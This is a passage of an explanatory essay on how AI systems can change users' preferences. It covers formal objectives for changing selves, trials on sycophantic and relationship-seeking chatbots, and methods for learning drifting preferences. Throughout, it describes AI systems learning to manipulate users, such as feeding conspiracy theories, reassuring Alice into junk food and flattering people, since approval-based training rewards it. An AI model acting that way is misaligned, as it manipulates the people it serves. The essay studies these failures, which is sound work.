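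Influenced Bob gets no such correction, because when the developer asks him again, he sincerely says he wants more conspiracy theories, and the AI provides them. Retraining helps when people dislike how they have changed and can say so, but it fails when the change includes approval of whatever caused it. In this idealised version, the AI would never have influenced natural Bob, but a person can reach the influenced state in other ways, such as through a different product, an earlier version of the system or chance. Retraining then makes that person's influenced preferences the new target.

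The developer's data also do not show how a preference arose. If users rate a feature more highly each quarter, they may have learned to use it well, or they may have become dependent on it. The developer would need a comparison group without the feature to tell how much of the change the feature caused, and even that would not show whether the change was for the better.

Retraining can also undo the protection of a short planning horizon. A recommender might pick one video at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 system as an example. Such a recommender plans only the next video, but its prediction includes everything the user watches afterwards, which depends partly on what it will recommend later. Each time the developer retrains the predictor on sessions from the latest deployment, the recommender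 gets better at choosing videos that lead to long sessions.

This loop is equivalent to policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If its predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, it converges on the same policy as an AI that plans for the whole session. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, and they also filter and reorder their results. Even so, a developer who wants to know how far ahead a system effectively optimises should look at the metric as well as the algorithm. A chatbot trained one reply at a time to maximise the chance that users return next month could effectively be optimising a month ahead.

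### Would a fuller model of the person solve it?

Another reply is that preferences only appear to change because the model leaves out the person's mental state, θ. This extends the earlier defence of fixed preferences, which added the teacher's purpose to the reward model's input. The developer would now add θ to the description of the world and use a single reward function, *R*(*s*, θ, *a*, *s*′, θ′).

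This works for the teacher because she agrees with both of her preferences. When she prepares a lesson, she does not object to the technical answers she reads for herself. But natural Bob and influenced Bob each object to the other's preferences. Even with θ in the function, the developer still has to decide what score to give for showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. If the developer uses influenced Bob's own score, +100, the function is the same as real-time reward, and the AI influences Bob. If the developer uses natural Bob's score, −100, the developer has chosen natural Bob's preferences over influenced Bob's.

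Carroll and colleagues prove that once a developer has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary MDP with a large enough state can represent any DR-MDP. The developer therefore doesn't need a DR-MDP to apply the rule. The advantage of using one is that the developer has to choose the rule openly, whereas with an ordinary MDP they could choose one by accident.

The payoffs alone do not determine which version of a person's preferences an AI should follow. In an appendix example with the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores nudges at +100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with energised Diana but with natural Bob. A rule that uses only the payoffs and transitions must treat the two cases identically, so those people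 would think it gets one of them wrong. A developer could add more facts, such as whether the change came through exercise or misinformation, but would then have to decide how much weight to give them.

### What the toy models leave open

These results show that certain objectives can fail, but they don't measure how often. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every version of the person's reward function and how each action changes it. That makes their negative results stronger, since the conflict remains even with perfect information. But they invented the reward values, and a real person may be much harder to influence than Bob.

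The definition of influence also requires a baseline in which the AI does nothing, which is hard to specify for a search engine or a news feed. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably affect how preferences form, so developers should govern that influence instead of hoping to avoid it.

The failures occur in practice only if people's preferences respond to what an AI does and training rewards the behaviour that changes them. Recent experiments mostly test the first condition.

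### Does using AI change what people want?

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

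| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group helps rule out other explanations. If people had warmed to AI over that month, or answered differently because they were taking a survey for the second time, this group should have changed too. Noise in individual answers would not shift only some of the groups in one direction.

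However, the groups were not well matched at the start. Before any conversations, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group, a larger difference than random assignment would usually produce. The trial enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, so uneven dropout may have contributed. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, and the difference between the groups remained.

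Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments, in which 944 people described an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The experiments show that a short conversation can change a preference, though most of this gap came from a shift towards people among those assigned to a human. By the counts in the paper's methods section, about 62% of that group had wanted an AI at the start, and the share fell to 45.5%. Among those assigned to the AI, the share barely moved, from about 68% to 70.1%.

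Some of these shifts probably reflect learning. People who talked to the AI rated it as more supportive than they had expected. Stigler and Becker might say that these people's tastes stayed the same and only their information changed. This distinction matters a great deal when judging whether a shift is objectionable, but it doesn't change the AI's incentives in a DR-MDP, because θ includes beliefs.

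#### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the AI's behaviour as well as the topic. It used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity, to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme the model was warm and talked about itself like a friend, and at the other it was cold and formal. The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths. They talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

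In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two and stayed stable.

A developer who collected ratings only in the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth by a factor of nearly three. They would still have ranked the versions correctly, because the warm ones remained ahead. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

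Other measures moved the opposite way. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46) after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also reported more sadness when their conversations ended, but no improvement in emotional or social health. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had one session, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on interest in companionship a month later, so ratings from a single session would have missed the increase.

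The 5.83 points are the difference between the warm and cold versions, so part of the difference may come from the cold versions putting people off companionship. The main trial had no group without AI, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session or four-week study. The increase in sadness is also ambiguous because most of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose access altogether. The question was worded the same way throughout, but by then it referred to a bigger loss.

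If liking falls while wanting rises, a system rewarded for how much people enjoy each conversation would gain less from warmth as the weeks passed. A system rewarded for bringing people back might gain more from it, even if those people enjoyed the conversations less.

#### When the first choice favours the AI that changes people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting one-shot choices with later changes in preference. In one study, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs. One was sycophantic and affirmed their views, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI. A developer who optimised for these choices would therefore build the sycophantic AI.

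In another study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AIs or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People are normally more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from an AI, but this difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the sycophantic AI than for users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people.

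These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation each. The shift towards seeking advice from the AI appeared early and persisted, but three weeks is too short to show whether it would keep growing, or fade once people stopped using the AI. All three research teams relied mainly on what people said they wanted, so the trials do not show how closely people's choices outside the study would match their answers.

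The trials also provide little evidence about the second condition, that training rewards behaviour that changes people, because the researchers chose how the AIs would behave and no system learned from participants' reactions. Shi and colleagues found that people whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, but people who already leaned that way may have prompted more validation. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was roughly as relationship-seeking as Llama at a steering strength of 0.28, and the effects on attachment and interest in companionship peaked at a strength of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term ratings may explain the trend, but companies may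 also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

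## Which preferences should count when a person changes

Even a developer who knew exactly how a person's preferences change would have to decide which of those preferences an AI system should serve. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, a user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order some.

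Suppose Alice gives the instruction in January and the order on a Friday in March. The assistant could refuse, suggest a healthy meal or place the order. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she orders junk food happily and often, which Carroll and colleagues imagine a system learning to do in training. The invented numbers below show how three versions of Alice might score these options. The third version will exist only if the assistant talks her out of her worries.

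| What the assistant does | January Alice | Friday Alice | Reassured Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10 | −5 | −10 |
| Suggests a healthy meal | 12 | −2 | −8 |
| Places the order | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Soothes her worries, then places every order | −50 | 0 | 50 |

### Earlier, present and final selves

January Alice has a strong claim because she expected to be tempted when she gave the instruction. An assistant that gives in on Friday fails to do what she asked. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster examines how people bind themselves in advance like this, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders.

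But an earlier wish can lose its force. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. Someone who plans in the morning to swim that evening usually wants to swim only if they still feel like it. A young man may want to be a poet whatever he comes to think later, but if he no longer cares about poetry at fifty, many people would say his old ambition gives him no reason to write it. Alice's instruction was also unconditional, because she meant it to override a later wish. If she is only tempted on Friday, she resembles Ulysses, who would thank his crew once the song was over. If she has given up her diet for good, she is more like the man who has lost interest in poetry. The assistant cannot tell from the order alone whether she is tempted or has given up the diet.

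January Alice also lacked relevant experience. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they value. People deciding whether to have such an experience therefore have no neutral standpoint from which to choose. Two months of dieting is a much smaller change, but Alice had not yet lived under her rule when she made it.

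The case for Friday Alice is simpler. She is an adult, she is the one who will eat or go without tonight, and overruling her is paternalistic. The closest objective in Carroll and colleagues' list is myopic reward, under which the AI maximises the score the person gives the current step and ignores all later ones. An assistant with this objective has no reason to make Alice easier to please next month, although it can still influence her for an immediate gain, as clickbait does. It also cannot provide the service she wanted in January. If she renews her instruction every Saturday morning and cancels it every Friday night, the assistant will obey her each time, and the instruction will never have any effect.

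What someone wants now may also reflect what they have been able to get. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point, drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Alice may prefer fast food because it is all she can afford. Similarly, if an assistant refuses her requests for junk food for a year, she may end up content without it, but her contentment would be weak evidence that refusing was right.

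A third possibility is to wait and let the final Alice judge everything that happened:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here θ<sub>*H*</sub> is her cognitive state at the end. Hindsight seems a reasonable standard because people often understand a decision better afterwards, but the assistant's actions determine which views she will hold when she looks back. Suppose Alice returns to her January views if the assistant refuses or suggests a healthy meal, and keeps her Friday views if it places the order. Refusing then scores 10, suggesting a healthy meal 12 and placing the order 10. Soothing her worries scores 50, because Alice judges it after being reassured. Under final reward, Bob's AI needs only one step to gain from influencing him, compared with three under real-time reward.

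The same dispute has arisen over nudges, the small changes in presentation that governments and companies use to steer choices. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge can cause people to approve of it, and suggested requiring their approval both before and after the nudge. Soothing Alice's worries passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's, because January Alice objects.

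### The Alice who would have existed without the AI

To stop the assistant from creating its own judge, a developer could ask what Alice would have wanted by March if she had never used it. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Each version of Alice counts in proportion to how likely she would have been to exist at that time if the AI had done nothing (the policy π<sub>noop</sub>). Reassured Alice therefore does not count unless Alice would have lost her worries anyway. Unlike an assistant that follows her January preferences forever, one that uses this weighting allows her to change.

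If Alice had a 30% chance of abandoning her diet by March without help, suggesting a healthy meal scores 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−2) = 7.8, and placing the order scores −0.5. If the chance was 70%, the healthy meal scores 2.2 and the order 5.5. Placing the order scores higher once the chance exceeds about 59%. So the weaker Alice's unaided willpower, the less the assistant helps her keep to her diet, although weak willpower may be why she asked for help.

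A stricter version forbids the AI to change how a person's preferences develop, and lets it maximise real-time reward within that limit. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. For example, Alice's assistant could hardly teach her to cook, because she might come to like vegetables as a result.

### An idealised self

Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (2004) is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, rather than on what any of their actual selves want. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person. In Carroll and colleagues' scheme, it is an example of privileged reward, in which the developer picks one reward function as correct and judges every step by it.

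Aiming for informed preferences works well when preferences change because people learn something. If new tests show that Alice's health problem has cleared up, her January instruction no longer serves its purpose, and a fully informed Alice would drop it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the approach can handle such cases, but object that it does not settle cases where someone's values change without any gain in knowledge. Alice may understand the risks as well as she did in January but now care more about eating out with friends.

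Nobody can consult the idealised Alice, either. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who defended a related theory in 1952, held that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. A developer can only estimate what such a person would say, and may substitute their own view of how Alice should live. Even if the estimate is correct, optimising for it could turn the actual Alice against the idealised preferences, as happened to Derek the poet.

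Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes a much smaller idealisation. At any moment, people are thinking about very few of their preferences, but a question from a friend or an email can bring others to mind. Armstrong's AI would estimate how a person would react to many such prompts, without actually posing them all. Each prompt would be short and treated as the first in a short period, such as a week. Some would raise problems the person had never considered. The AI would avoid long chains of reflection because they would give it more power to change the person's values. Armstrong calls this the "very first tentative step" of Yudkowsky's proposal.

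For Alice, one prompt might be "Would you want a friend to keep you to this promise?" and another "Should a machine decide what an adult eats?" She could well answer yes to the first and no to the second, which would support opposite actions on Friday. Armstrong expects such contradictions, and more of them on unfamiliar questions than on ordinary ones, but argues that the pattern of answers still carries information. The method therefore gives the developer more evidence about Alice but no rule for resolving the contradictions in it. Because the answers depend on phrasing, the method also has the problem of constructed preferences.

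### Giving every self a say

Instead of picking one self, a developer could combine them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people make decisions by a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves:

$$U(a)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(a), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the utility that self *i* assigns to option *a*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that self's weight. If the three Alices have equal weights, placing the order scores highest, at 3.3. If reassured Alice gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, soothing her worries scores highest, at 12.5. The result depends on the weights. It also depends on whether the sum should include a self who does not yet exist and whose creation may require the assistant to manipulate Alice.

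Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's theory as a significant step forward, but worry that people who reassess their weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose Alice always gives her current self a weight of 60%, and leaves reassured Alice out. In January, the healthy meal scores 6.4 and the order 1, so she plans on healthy meals. By Friday, the weights of the two Alices have swapped, and the order scores 4 and the healthy meal 3.6. She abandons the plan even though neither version of her has changed her scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that weighting the "time-slices" of a person overlooks the practical unity that makes them one person.

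Carroll and colleagues' own proposal gives each self a veto. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person who could come to exist considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the total reward that version θ of the person expects from policy π. The ParetoUD objective picks a Pareto efficient policy from the list, meaning that no other policy on the list is better for one version without being worse for another. It allows the AI to influence people, provided no version of them objects.

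If doing nothing means that no junk food arrives, it is equivalent to refusing the order. All three Alices prefer the healthy meal to a refusal, so ParetoUD selects it. But Carroll and colleagues intend the comparison to be with a world in which the system does not exist, and in that world Alice might phone the restaurant. The baseline scores would then be the same as for placing the order. Both the refusal and the healthy meal would fail because Friday Alice objects, so the assistant could not help her keep her January promise.

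When the versions of a person disagree too much, ParetoUD allows only inaction. This protects natural Bob from conspiracy theories, but it also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her to exercise. Kanwal and Tran argue that in real settings ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction much of the time.

ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks harmful. In an appendix example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD selects this policy, even though the man's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5 because he worries more and still misses his target. The veto does not prevent this because each version of the man compares this policy with the alternative at its own fixed level of anxiety.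 The distress from that anxiety lowers both ratings equally, so no version counts the harm of becoming more anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess and acknowledge that their formalism cannot directly express a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another.

### Judging how the change came about

A person who has changed can be a poor judge of the change, so some researchers look at how it happened. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop contribution, Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. AI systems could then fail by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. A system would plausibly cause an illegitimate change if it soothed Alice's worries to raise her satisfaction score, and it would prevent a legitimate one if it held her to her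 January instruction after she had spent a year thinking it over.

Ammann provisionally tests a change in preferences by how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and spends weeks listening until they love it, passes. A cult member whose group drilled them into loving jazz fails, although both people end up with the same taste. Someone who picks up the taste from a video recommender falls in between.

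Alice's January request is hard to judge by this test because she made it freely, but meant it to make changing course harder later. If the assistant always protects her ability to change course, it cannot give her the help she asked for. It could let her change the rule only after a delay or outside mealtimes, but someone would still have to decide how long a delay is compatible with self-direction.

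Kanwal and Tran try to state conditions of this kind formally. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while keeping within five limits on how the person's preferences develop:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from the preferences they hold at the end.
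- Bounded influence limits how far the AI moves their preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences do not grow on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

One condition can rule out influence that another would allow. Alice endorses her new life after the assistant reassures her, so reflective endorsement would allow the reassurance, but epistemic integrity would rule it out if it was false. If Alice had been overestimating her risk, accurate reassurance would satisfy both conditions, and only a limit on influence or a conflict with her deeper values could still rule it out.

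Bounded influence has the most detailed formula. Let π be the AI's policy, π<sub>0</sub> the baseline and *d* a measure of distance between preferences:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B, \qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}$$

Kanwal and Tran intend *B* to limit the total influence and δ<sub>max</sub> its speed, but δ<sub>max</sub> actually limits how far a person may ever move from the baseline, because Δ(*t*) is the whole gap from the baseline at time *t*, not the change since the previous step. The sum counts that gap again at every step, so even a small lasting change can use up the budget. If a cooking lesson permanently raised Alice's concern for her health by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sum taken weekly would exceed a budget of 5 within a year. The formula also compares averages, so it could miss the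 influence of an assistant that had an even chance of making her much more or much less concerned, since the average might not change.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measures, limits and baseline open, and say that choosing them involves moral commitments. The baseline might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They also concede that comparing with no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because some intervention may be needed to restore their agency.

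### Measuring influence

Researchers can measure some of this, most easily the size of a shift. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot did not change significantly.

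The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but random error would also tend to move extreme ratings toward the middle when people rate a second time. The control ratings are a weak check on this because they averaged near the middle of the scale, but Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses ruled out this explanation. Because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, the researchers infer that people did not notice the influence, although this tests awareness only indirectly.

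An AI can influence people's values without being instructed to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that three language models withheld recommendations and left decisions about dilemmas to the participants. Participants' average value priorities still shifted temporarily towards a more personal focus with all three models. They rated the models favourably, and the shift was not reflected in their ratings. Satisfaction scores would therefore not show a developer that a system had exceeded a limit on influence.

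The quality of the process is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, the warning sign was a user handing moral questions to the AI. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for distortion of any kind. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average.

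Most of these ratings concern potential, because a single transcript seldom shows what the user valued beforehand or did next. The exceptions include users who sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted them as not their own. Regret is useful evidence that something went wrong, but its absence proves little, since Alice has no regrets after being reassured. Trials can show how much an AI changed someone, and transcripts can show some of how it did so, but neither can establish how much change is acceptable.

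### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not be aligned with preferences at all. They propose aligning a system with the norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask labellers which response is more helpful or less harmful. The labeller applies a standard for good responses instead of reporting what they personally want, so the preference data is evidence about the standard.

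For general-purpose systems, the standard would be a good assistant. It does not assume it knows what people want, or carry their preferences over between contexts without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps people make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It understands that someone's values can take priority over their immediate request. It lets those values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them, and respects other people's interests.

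On Friday, an assistant of this kind might remind Alice of what she said in January, ask whether she wants to make an exception or drop the rule, and then respect her answer. Better still, it would have asked her in January how to handle a change of mind. The right response also depends on the assistant's role. A delivery app should probably just take the order, while a diet coach Alice hired to be strict has more reason to argue. None of this requires a formula for deciding which preferences are truly Alice's. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

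Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant supports "normatively acceptable" forms of change, but someone still has to decide which forms are acceptable, which is the problem Ammann and Kanwal and Tran were trying to solve. The assistant must also still learn what Alice wants, and its evidence will have the usual defects. Role norms mainly guide how it acts when that evidence is uncertain or conflicting.

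Norms change too. Doctors once routinely withheld bad news for a patient's own good, and most now regard informed consent as basic. An assistant trained on medical norms from 1950 would be out of date, much as one trained on Alice's preferences from January would be. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could extend from one person's preferences to the collective preferences of a society. Lock-in and influence would then be possible across a whole society. If most assistants gave way to whatever a user said last, people might come to expect this, and later labellers would rate it as good assistance.

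Still, norms have practical advantages as a target. They usually change more slowly than one person's preferences, and an assistant cannot change them by persuading one user. People can also state norms publicly, criticise them and revise them deliberately. To keep those advantages, developers would need to review the norms regularly and include the judgements of people who do not use the system, since the system may have helped shape its users' expectations.

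## Updating a preference model as new choices arrive

An assistant needs an estimate of what Alice prefers now, whichever of her selves it serves. Each new choice adds evidence, but old choices become less reliable evidence if her preferences drift. Researchers have built several kinds of systems that learn from choices as they arrive, and these systems differ mainly in how they treat old choices.

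### Scores that depend on the date

The dynamic Bradley–Terry model adds the time *t* to the reward function, so the same response can have a different score on a different date:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,t) - r(x,y',t)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting a separate reward function for every date would take a large number of comparisons from each one. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead estimate only the present reward function and give older choices less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

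$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x_i)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y'_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_i|x_i)}\right)$$

In comparison *i*, made at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, the person chose *y<sub>i</sub>* over *y′<sub>i</sub>*, and *T* is the present. The loss adds only a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, to the ordinary DPO loss. A choice from the latest period has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a choice made 20 periods earlier has a weight of 0.36. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

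Son and colleagues prove a limit on the method's regret, the reward it loses under present preferences compared with the best available policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\; n^{-1/4}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* the number of features that describe a response, and *B<sub>T</sub>* a cap on the total drift. The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, which means that it scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that the features and weights are bounded, that the data cover the relevant kinds of response, and that every period supplies a similar number of comparisons. Finally, the developer must know *B<sub>T</sub>* in advance, because the theorem sets γ to 1 − √(*B<sub>T</sub>*/*dT*).

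Under this bound, halving the regret takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in similar results for fixed preferences. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, the drift term *B<sub>T</sub>* grows in proportion to *n*, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The theorem guarantees convergence only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of *n*, so it applies to people whose preferences are settling down.

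### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues made datasets in which preferences changed at known times, and used them to tune Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model. One dataset used survey questions on global issues, with labels that moved gradually over 100 periods from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Non-stationary DPO ranked over 60% of test pairs in line with the final country's opinion, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO, perhaps because the test date never appeared in its training data.

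In another dataset, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain period and from a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed nearly all the labels, discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. When it reversed 70% of them or fewer, the two methods performed about equally. They also performed about equally when nothing changed, so discounting at this rate did no harm.

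A third test switched the labels from helpfulness to safety, and the researchers calculated γ from the true date of the switch, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. For a switch at period 81, their formula gives γ = 0.76. The labels in all these tests also changed far more than most people's preferences do in a few months, so the results show that discounting can handle large drift, but they don't show how often developers need it.

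The trained model is still a snapshot, though a more recent one. Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will interact with a model aligned to their past preferences.

### How fast to forget

Suppose someone makes one choice per period and picks *A* over *B* 80% of the time for 50 periods. Their preference then changes, and they pick *A* only 20% of the time for 10 periods. Pooling all 60 choices equally gives an expected estimate of (50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/60 = 70%. If each choice instead has 0.9 times the weight of the next one, the last 10 choices have a total weight of 6.5 and the first 50 a total weight of 3.5, so the expected estimate falls to about 41%.

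Discounting also leaves less data to average over. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted choices that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals (Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*)²/Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*², where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of choice *i*, and is about 19 for a discount of 0.9.

| Discount | Expected estimate (truth: 20%) | Effective sample | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
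| None | 70% | 60 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 41% | 19 | 9 points |
| 0.8 | 26% | 9 | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3 | 23 points |

Counting both kinds of error, 0.8 is the most accurate of these rates, and 0.5 is about as inaccurate as 0.9. If the system only has to decide which option the person prefers, 0.9 is usually enough, since 41% already puts *B* ahead. Without discounting, *B* would not move ahead until the new preference had lasted more than 50 periods.

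If a person's preferences never change, discounting older choices only adds error. A discount of 0.5 gives the latest choice half of the total weight. If the person steadily picks *A* 80% of the time, the system will still rank *B* above *A* whenever their latest choice is *B*, which is one time in five.

### When old answers should keep their weight

The best-known evidence against discounting older choices comes from film ratings. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave between 1999 and 2005. He tried reducing the weight of older ratings at many exponential rates and tested each rate on later ratings. Predictions improved as the decay became gentler and were best with no decay, even though customers' tastes did change.

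Koren's explanation is that many old preferences persist and each customer supplies few ratings. Old ratings also help to show which films appeal to the same people, even if one of those people has since moved on. He therefore kept all the data and let parts of the model vary with time:

$$\hat r_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i^{\top} p_u(t)$$

The predicted rating of film *i* by customer *u* combines the overall average μ, the customer's generosity *b<sub>u</sub>*, the film's popularity *b<sub>i</sub>*, and the match between the film's characteristics *q<sub>i</sub>* and the customer's tastes *p<sub>u</sub>*. The customer's generosity and tastes and the film's popularity can change over time, while the other terms stay fixed. Tracking generosity and tastes separately distinguishes a change in taste from a change in how people use the scale. In early 2004, for example, the average Netflix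 rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to over 3.6. Discounting old ratings alone would not show whether customers were enjoying films more or rating more generously.

Discounting older choices also fails when preferences alternate. If the teacher who wants technical answers for herself spends a week preparing lessons, a discounted model will learn to give simple answers just as she goes back to her own reading. An assistant also should not give Alice's January instruction less weight as it ages, since she gave it so that it would outlast later choices.

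In other cases, only some of a person's preferences change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 pairs of a user profile and an interest category over time. Interest kept recurring in 77% of them and faded in 13%. Sudden bursts of interest could reflect either a passing need or the start of a lasting one.

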